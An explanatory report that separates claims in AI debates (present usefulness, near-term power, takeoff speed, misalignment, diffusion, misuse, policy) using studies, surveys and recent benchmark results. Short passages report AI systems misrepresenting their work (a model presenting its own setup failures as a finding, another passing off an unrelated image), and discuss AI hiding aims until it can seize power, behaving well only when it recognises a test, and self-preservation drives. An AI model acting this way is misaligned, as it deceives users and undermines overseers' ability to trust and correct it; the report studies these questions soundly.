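# Separating the Claims in Arguments about AI Capability and Risk

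## What separate claims do people argue about when they argue about AI?

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about several separate questions: how useful today's systems are, how capable later systems will be and by when, how quickly AI will improve once it helps to build itself, and whether it will do what its makers intend. Different evidence bears on each question, and a person's answer to one need not determine their answers to the others. In public debate, however, people tend to bundle the claims, which means they treat them as one and take a judgment about one as a judgment about all.

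Someone might say, "AI is just fancy autocomplete, so the talk of it taking over is hype and nobody needs to regulate it." The phrase "fancy autocomplete" came up in a political dispute in February 2026. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for the AI news site Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to engage seriously with the technology. As Bracy restated the charge in *The Critics are Right*, the left was dismissing AI as autocomplete and so making itself irrelevant to a public that now largely sees AI as revolutionary.

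The sentence makes at least five claims: chatbots work by predicting text, they are not much use, they will not become powerful, they will not slip out of human control, and governments do not need to regulate them. The word "so" suggests that each claim follows from the one before it, but none does. We can find out whether a text predictor is useful only by watching people work with it. A government may have good reason to regulate even a weak system, such as one that wrongly refuses people benefits. The opposite argument has the same fault: "AI wrote my report in ten minutes, so it will soon outthink us all and turn on us."

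### The four main claims

Present usefulness is the claim that today's AI systems give real value in the work people use them for. The best evidence comes from comparing the same work with and without the tool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two such comparisons. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants using the model GPT-4 finished more tasks and did them better when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse than colleagues without it when they were not. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, experienced software developers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. Newer models have since replaced those used in both trials, so these figures can't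 be used to judge current tools. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason not to base the claim on users' own reports.

Near-term power is the claim that AI will match or exceed skilled people at most cognitive work within a stated number of years. The number matters because saying "AI will be powerful one day" commits the speaker to very little. Scores on standard tests are weak evidence for the claim, partly because test questions leak into the models' training data. Sarma and colleagues think it would be more informative to see whether the next, larger generation of models can handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Steady success would support the claim, and a plateau despite much greater computing power would count against it.

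Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, especially once AI helps to build AI. Specialists measure it in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used clock time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or longer. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, used economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year, which would still be extremely rapid growth by any historical standard. The two measures can give different results if AI improves quickly inside a laboratory before anyone outside uses it. The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, together with visibly faster results. The share alone would not be enough, as Sarma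 and colleagues point out, because developers may need more and more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. AI companies also hold most of the relevant data.

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. It can be minor, as when a chatbot flatters its users against its developers' wishes, and no catastrophe follows. The alarming version of the claim requires a system that is both misaligned and capable, which is why people easily confuse the claim that AI is misaligned with the claim that it will soon be powerful. Evidence of misalignment would be systems that break their instructions in a consistent direction, especially when they can do so unobserved. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the system can recognise the test.

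### Three claims that slip in with them

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, as distinct from its capabilities. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Organisations then build it into products and workflows. Later still, its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

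Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. It differs from misalignment because the system does what its users want. The relevant evidence is how much an AI system adds to what a criminal or a hostile state could do without it. This claim does not depend on AI reaching human level in every area, since a system with large gaps in its abilities might still be dangerous in hacking or biology.

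Claims about what governments should do are recommendations, and a forecast can't support a recommendation without some view of what matters and which risks are worth taking. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecasts may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently.

The claims differ in kind. *Why They Disagree*, by the management scholars Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), sorts the premises of an argument into definitions, present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and evaluations. In this scheme, whether AI is useful now is a question of present fact, while how powerful it will soon be is a forecast. Claims about misalignment rest largely on a belief about what sort of behaviour training causes. What governments should do is an evaluation that depends on all the others.

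The three scholars then used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. In each pair they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if everything else were settled. On whether AI threatens human existence, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and only 11 percent about values. One pair sets Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people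 could recover from a failure. Values may matter more elsewhere, since these guests mostly talk about science and don't represent the general public. The speakers also left more than two-fifths of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

### How one number can hide two opposite forecasts

A probability is a number between 0 and 100 percent that expresses how likely a person thinks something is. A conditional probability expresses how likely they think one thing is, assuming another has happened. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that this rule holds even if the events are not independent, because the conditional probability already accounts for any link between them.

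Suppose Person A gives powerful AI by 2035 a 60 percent chance, and gives a fast takeoff a 40 percent chance if powerful AI comes. Person B gives 95 percent and 10 percent. They agree about danger: both put the chance of disaster at 20 percent after a fast takeoff and 5 percent after a slow one. To keep the sum simple, neither expects a disaster without powerful AI by 2035. Their totals are:

Person A: 0.60 × (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.066, or 6.6 percent

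Person B: 0.95 × (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.062, or about 6.2 percent

Each of these totals is a p(doom), a person's single probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The two people assign very different probabilities to the individual steps, but they would seem to agree if they stated only their totals.

| Outcome | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI by 2035 | 40% | 5% |
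| Powerful AI, slow takeoff | 36% | 85.5% |
| Powerful AI, fast takeoff | 24% | 9.5% |
| Disaster after a slow takeoff | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Disaster after a fast takeoff | 4.8% | 1.9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the risk A estimates comes from a fast takeoff, while more than two-thirds of B's comes from a slow one. If powerful AI arrived in 2030 and nobody yet knew how fast it would improve, A's estimate would rise from 6.6 to 11 percent, while B's would rise only from 6.2 to 6.5. If it then became clear that the takeoff was slow, both would estimate 5 percent. A and B agree on how dangerous each kind of takeoff is, but disagree about which kind is coming and whether powerful AI will arrive by 2035.

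Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are hard to compare because the people who give them have not agreed on the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy, 46 percent for Christiano, 20 percent for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. LeCun's figure is effectively zero. Many of these people give no time limit. Some mean extinction, while others include a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs. They also assume different things about how hard alignment is and how well institutions will respond. Few of the well-known estimates meet the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, which requires a catastrophe probability to specify the event, the period, the setting in which people use the AI, and the evidence and assumptions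 behind it.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the overall probability by combining estimates of its parts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides it into four component probabilities and describes its inputs as only "rough numerical guesses". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk* (2022), warns that the number of steps can affect the result. Even a rough breakdown helps a listener see which part of the forecast to question.

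### Earlier attempts to list the questions

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, listed three of these debates in a talk in May 2025 and published a written version the next month in her newsletter, Rising Tide. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) covers how far the current way of building AI can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future systems will still basically be tools. Toner leaves out p(doom) and the date when human-level AI might arrive because she finds neither productive to debate. She also leaves out what AI will do to society and what anyone should do about it, so her list doesn't cover diffusion or policy.

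Toner's question about the current way of building AI is close to the claim about near-term power, but it concerns a method instead of a date. Someone can doubt the method and still expect human-level AI fairly soon. LeCun thinks that language models of the present type cannot reach human level, yet in 2024 he also said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. As evidence that the current approach could be enough, Toner points out that progress since about 2010 has come from many small and medium-sized improvements, without needing a great breakthrough. As evidence against it, she lists invented facts, unreliability, overconfidence and the lack of a working long-term memory in the models of spring 2025. She also describes two responses to a METR graph, which showed that the length of task an AI system could complete was doubling about every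 seven months. Some people extended the line to month-long tasks by 2030. Others objected that the systems succeeded only half the time, and only on self-contained problems in software and reasoning.

Takeoff speed depends on how much AI can improve AI. Toner gave two modest examples. Google had used its own model to speed up the training of a model by about 1 percent, and the lead engineer of Anthropic's programming tool said that the tool had written around 80 percent of its own code. Sarma and colleagues record that by February 2026 OpenAI was describing a new model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Toner also named three bottlenecks that affect how far AI can improve AI without human help: errors that people must check, a lack of research judgment, and experiments that take time in the physical world.

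Her question about tools is broader than misalignment. If AI remains a tool, its goals hardly matter and the main worry is that people will misuse it. If it becomes more independent, its goals matter a great deal, though they might still be the ones its makers wanted. She also suggests a middle possibility, in which AI keeps running and pushes towards certain results without being a mind, as a market or a bureaucracy does.

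Steve Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, gives a longer and looser list in *What Are the Real Questions in AI*, an essay from around the end of 2024. He asks how great AI's impact will be and when, whether a catastrophe could come without warning, whether countries can cooperate, whether it is safer for one power or many to hold advanced AI, and whether AI systems should have rights. Newman starts from policy and works back to the assumptions behind it, while Toner keeps to the technology.

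Several of his questions contain smaller ones. He notes that impact covers how far capabilities advance, whether progress stops near human level, and how quickly companies learn to use the results, which this report calls near-term power, takeoff speed and diffusion. His main example shows how hard these are to keep apart. In 2023 Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth. *What Are the Real Questions in AI* presents these as rival visions. The two men surely did expect different futures, but a person could hold both estimates without contradiction, because Christiano's is a small chance of an extreme ability and Cowen's is a best guess about an economic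 effect.

His question about catastrophe without warning likewise covers both an engineered pandemic, which would be misuse, and an AI that hides its aims until it can seize power, which would be misalignment. Cooperation between countries and the number of powers with advanced AI are political facts that policies depend on. The question of rights is outside the four claims, and he concedes that facts may never settle it.

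Newman argues more broadly that disagreements that seem to be about values often come from unstated assumptions about facts. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues gives this some support, though the disputed "facts" in it are mostly forecasts and beliefs about causes. Neither Toner nor Newman lists present usefulness separately. Both were writing about disagreements over the future, but the autocomplete sentence and many ordinary conversations about AI start from the present.

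### Who accepts which claims

The table compares six recognisable positions on the four main claims and on diffusion. "Open" means that someone holding the position could answer either way. The examples include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to build powerful AI before its rivals do. The "economic sceptic" is a type that Sarma and colleagues describe.

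| Position | Useful now? | Powerful soon? | Fast takeoff? | Misaligned? | Fast diffusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fancy autocomplete" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes | No, decades away | No | No, a tool under control | No |
| New methods needed (LeCun) | Yes | Doubtful | No, gradual | No, people set its goals | Open |
| Economic sceptic | Open | Possibly | Possibly, inside laboratories | Open | No |
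| Win the race (Aschenbrenner) | Yes | Yes, by 2027 | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Control is impossible (Yampolskiy) | Open | Open | Too fast for safety work | Yes, in the long run | Open |

The rows are simplified, and people's views often span two of them. Even so, a person's view in the first column is a poor guide to their views in the others. LeCun and Aschenbrenner can agree that today's systems are useful and disagree about almost everything that comes after. Forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years also disagree about takeoff. Sarma and colleagues observe that even *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

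### Why people bundle the claims

Vague terms help blur separate claims together, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) does so more than most. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of it or of close relatives. Some require only that a system perform most economically valuable work as well as people do. Another requires a system to form and pursue its own complex goals, which includes much of what people fear about misalignment. Another requires it to automate nearly all AI research, which assumes the mechanism behind a fast takeoff. "Transformative AI" requires an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which also requires the technology to spread quickly. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore agree only on the year. In 2024 RAND exercises with policy specialists, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the definition they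 had in mind and how much time they thought was left.

Trust in the speaker is another cause. Listeners usually cannot check a technical claim, so they judge the person making it and apply that judgment to everything else the person says. AI companies make this worse by both selling a product and warning about it. Someone who distrusts the sales talk may dismiss the warning as more advertising, and someone impressed by the product may also accept the company's predicted dates. A company's interest in being believed is a reason to look for independent evidence on each claim, but it does not show that any of them is false.

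Group loyalty can also affect which claims people accept. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and think talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. Part of this clustering is sound reasoning, since a person who expects AI to have no goals of its own has good reason to worry less about losing control of it. Part may come from what people have read, because the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. With a response rate of about 10 percent, the survey cannot show how much loyalty adds, but Field notes that the online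 debate has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

People who argue about AI do not divide along a single line. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an article in which Toner and Zachary Arnold describe "doomers", who fear for human survival, and "ethicists", who care about surveillance and unfair labour practices now. The two groups attack each other while large technology companies prepare to oppose regulation of either kind, although the two concerns are compatible. Party politics also influences the argument, even though a person's politics do not settle what they think of a machine. In February 2026 a writer for the video-game site Aftermath, a self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover", was watching fellow leftists debate whether "the left hates technology".

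## If AI disappoints today, does it follow that it will stay weak or harmless?

People who call AI "only autocomplete" often add that it will never matter much. Others see an AI system do something remarkable and conclude that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, must be close. Both groups treat an observation about today's systems as a forecast. Those who expect AI to stay weak sometimes conclude that it will be harmless, which is a separate claim.

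### The 2026 dispute on the American left

Kagan-Kans's essay for Transformer collected examples of left-wing writers and magazines expressing the view that AI is a kind of autocomplete. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 all printed versions of the same idea. Kagan-Kans objected that these writers used a description of how AI works to settle what it can do now and in the future.

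Saying that a language model "just predicts the next word" is accurate but incomplete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, across an enormous amount of text. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer, and recent models also practise working through problems step by step. Kagan-Kans argued that a system may need to build some internal picture of the world to predict well in millions of different cases. He compared the dismissive "just" to an old argument that carbon dioxide is too scarce to affect the climate because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. That argument overlooks how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

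Much of the autocomplete view comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. In a 2021 paper, she and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce plausible sentences without knowing what the words refer to. Bender holds that a model trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. If she is right, this is true of such models however capable they are, so we can't use it to predict how capable they will become. A person could agree with her and still expect AI to write most of the world's software. Her view gives some reason to expect fluent falsehoods, but we would have to measure how common they are and how often people catch them.

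n+1 went further and made a forecast. In autumn 2025 the magazine told its readers that progress was already slowing with the release of GPT-5 and would stall. This is the inference from present disappointment to future weakness in its plainest form, and Kagan-Kans noted that three much stronger models came out within weeks.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026) by pointing to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, and popular support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. He also cited the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, who wanted to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs. He suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

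Hardly any of Merchant's evidence depends on how capable AI is. Screenwriters have reason to strike if they think studios will use AI against them, whether or not it writes well. Merchant doesn't deny that AI is useful. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he said there was little controversy over its ability to write code. He wrote in *On Refusing AI* that opponents of AI have seen what it can do and are now asking whether they want it in a given part of life at all.

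Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups in California, mostly sided with the critics of the left, but for different reasons from Kagan-Kans's. She thinks it makes no political difference whether human-level AI is close, because AI is already changing society enough to need a political response. She complains that campaigners who call AI fake cannot then explain to the public why it needs rules.

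The three writers were mostly answering different questions. Kagan-Kans asked whether left-wing intellectuals understand the technology, Merchant asked who is persuading the public, and Bracy asked what a campaign needs. Merchant may be right that the left is winning over voters even if n+1 was wrong about the pace of progress. Bracy's point holds for rules about layoffs or workplace surveillance. It is less convincing for measures against AI that escapes human control, because the need for them depends heavily on how capable AI becomes.

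### A weak system can still do harm

Left-wing critics say that managers want to replace workers with AI, and also that AI can't do the work. Both can be true, because managers act on what they believe AI can do, though Kagan-Kans thought the two claims contradicted each other. Doctorow fears that employers will dismiss good workers, install bad systems, and find nobody to rehire when the systems fail. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly predict that AI will make jobs worse without replacing them. If these critics are right, the harm comes partly from exaggerating what AI can do, and a weaker system would do more damage to anyone who relied on it.

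This is the sceptics' strongest argument. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with Merchant, Hayes considered how a technology might transform society without working very well. Her examples included robotaxis that get people arrested and Google's changes to its search engine.

Weak systems can also mislead the people who use them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked leading models to do some of its own work. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave those models so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who did not check the setup would have formed a false belief about AI that a more competent system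 would not have caused.

So a disappointing technology is not necessarily harmless. But this argument applies only to today's systems. The fear that people will lose their jobs to bad AI is no reason to think that AI will stay bad.

### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology but calls the results terrible instead of wonderful. By this standard, a critic who warns that chatbots will soon abolish office work repeats the companies' sales pitch. Vice applied the idea to AI when introducing a podcast with Vinsel, joking that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". The Aftermath writer who joined the dispute on the left cited Merchant's similar point that most of this talk about AI serves as advertising.

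There are good reasons to be suspicious of AI companies' warnings about their technology. A company gains if investors think its product is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, because such a product would also be very valuable. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had hurt its own credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at the University of Cambridge, said that newcomers hear chief executives warn that their technology might destroy the world, see them build it, and decide that they are either psychopaths or insincere. An executive may instead sincerely believe that a rival would build it anyway.

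The marketing argument fails to separate the effect of a warning, the motive behind it, and its truth. A warning may help sell a product even if the person giving it is sincere, and it may be correct even if they are not. If a chief executive would predict powerful AI whether or not it was coming, the prediction isn't evidence either way, and a listener should rely on whatever other evidence there is. To treat the prediction as evidence against powerful AI, one would have to show that executives are more likely to make it when it is false.

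It would also be hard to sort the evidence by motive. Two of the most useful findings for a sceptic are that AI slowed experienced developers down and that AI agents at first succeeded at 2.5 percent of real freelance projects. The first comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The second comes from a test that Scale AI, a company, developed with the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. METR and the Center for AI Safety might seem to have an interest in making AI look powerful, yet they published results that made it look weak.

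Academic researchers are also a skewed sample. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Kagan-Kans that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because they need its computing power. Listening only to universities or only to companies therefore gives a distorted picture of how optimistic researchers are. Vinsel's idea is most useful as advice to critics to check what a technology can do before they praise or condemn it.

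### Developers and scientists who say AI saves them time

One way to test whether AI disappoints today is to measure whether it makes people faster at their own work. In the METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the same large, mature software projects. Each developer listed real tasks, usually bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or prohibit AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their screens as they worked. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5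 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both numbers by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. In this trial, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so the trial measured how long a given job took.

The 19 percent slowdown had a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. At 19 percent, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and economists and machine-learning experts had forecast 61 or 62. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

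Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless. The developers in their study were experts on unusually large projects with high standards for new code. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programmers wrote a very simple web server 56 percent faster with AI. METR wrote in August 2025 that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

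METR began a larger trial that same month, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR distrusted the figures mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an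 hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and its progress report for February 2026 described the effect of newer models as material acceleration. So within about a year, the best available evidence went from showing a slowdown to indicating a probable speedup of unknown size. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, people tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps over working without AI.

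Speeding up individual tasks may increase final output only slightly. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million pieces of work, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. AI tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but only part of the gain showed up in finished software. With AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the delay came from code review, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

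*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as laboratory experiments. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI had produced.

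The scientists estimated the seven hours of savings themselves, and METR's developers had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. That is a better reason for caution than the fact that Google sells AI, since it would apply whoever had paid for the study. The study also recruited through online panels, where heavy users of AI may be over-represented. The answers about bottlenecks seem more reliable, because a scientist can notice a backlog of untested ideas more easily than estimate how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Such bottlenecks are one reason some people expect AI to change the economy slowly, however capable it is.

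### From one freelance project in forty to two in five

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do a whole job to a standard a client would accept. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's instructions and files, and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

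In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

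The rise to 15.8 percent came partly from better models and partly from the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the setup. A second AI agent criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A low score can therefore reflect how people use a model as well as what it can do.

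Evaluators can also easily overrate the work. One project was to produce a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the 3D model. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had built and tuned on older models passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.25 percent. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

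The failures also do not follow a simple pattern. On these projects, AI was no less successful at the jobs that took people longer. It might finish digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, then fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A user who tries AI on the kind of task it fails at may get a very poor impression of it.

People can misjudge current AI by relying on results from older models. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Epoch's article about automating its own work judged how ready AI was by citing 2.5 percent as the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index. That number was right for October 2025, but the Center for AI Safety had published a figure six times higher months before the comment, and Anthropic announced 41.3 percent the day after it.

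### High scores on tests and failures at work

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. It consists of small game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent in a run that ARC Prize verified (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

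Anyone who concluded from the score of under 1 percent that AI could not handle unfamiliar problems would have been badly wrong within eight months. Epoch's test of its own work shows that the score of 100 percent does not mean AI can now do any unfamiliar job.

Epoch's researchers listed what they would expect of an employee on regular tasks such as coding, designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the AI's work against that list. In October 2026 the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues explained that this did not mean the models were 65 percent of the way to replacing anyone, since the remaining requirements may have been harder. Epoch would also have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

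*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. In one partial success, two of Anthropic's models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

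Epoch's result depends partly on how it chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers drop tasks once AI has mastered them, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails at. The removal was reasonable, but readers who see only the headline result will miss the progress behind it.

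In the same month, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of Epoch's requirements, scored 79 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.3 percent on freelance projects, and completed none of Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard. A person could accurately quote any of these results, and the impression of how good AI is would vary greatly depending on which one they chose.

### From an impressive demonstration to superintelligence

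When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, it said that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Mowshowitz reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". It would be a mistake to dismiss these results, because they show that the system can do some things that very few people can.

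Successes in mathematics don't show that an AI system can do everything that people find easier. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof and reject a wrong step at once, so the system can keep trying until it succeeds. Hall contrasts this with a prediction about what a protein does, which scientists have to test in a living system. Epoch's models likewise did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgment. A company also chooses which successes to announce, and readers don't see the failures it leaves out.

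Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but without some of its safeguards. In its 2026 evaluation, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with easily verified results, and separately considered whether it could fully automate AI research. METR was uncertain about this but thought it unlikely. Forecasts of imminent superintelligence usually depend on this ability, because they assume that AI will take over the work of improving AI.

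### How much should a disappointing result change a forecast?

AI's usefulness today is some evidence of its power in the near term. If AI does a job well today, it will almost certainly be able to do it next year. But a failure today doesn't establish an upper limit on its ability, because the failure may be due to the model, the setup, the choice of task or the person using it, and developers may remove any of these obstacles.

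Suppose that in October 2025 someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would match skilled freelancers at most remote work by 2030. The person then learned that the best agent could complete only 2.5 percent of projects. If AI really was on course to match freelancers by 2030, a score that low in 2025 might still have been 70 percent likely, because even a fast improver has to start somewhere. If AI was not on course, it might have been 90 percent likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

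0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

The disappointing score should lower the person's estimate only from 50 to 44 percent. The rise to 41.3 percent over the next 13 months is stronger evidence, because the two futures differ more in how likely they make it. If such a rise was 60 percent likely with AI on course and 20 percent likely otherwise, the estimate becomes:

0.44 × 0.6 / (0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.2) ≈ 0.70

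The inputs are only illustrations. Someone who thinks the remaining projects are much harder than the ones AI has already mastered would choose different numbers and get a lower estimate. But a trend on a fixed test is usually a better guide to the future than a single score, good or bad.

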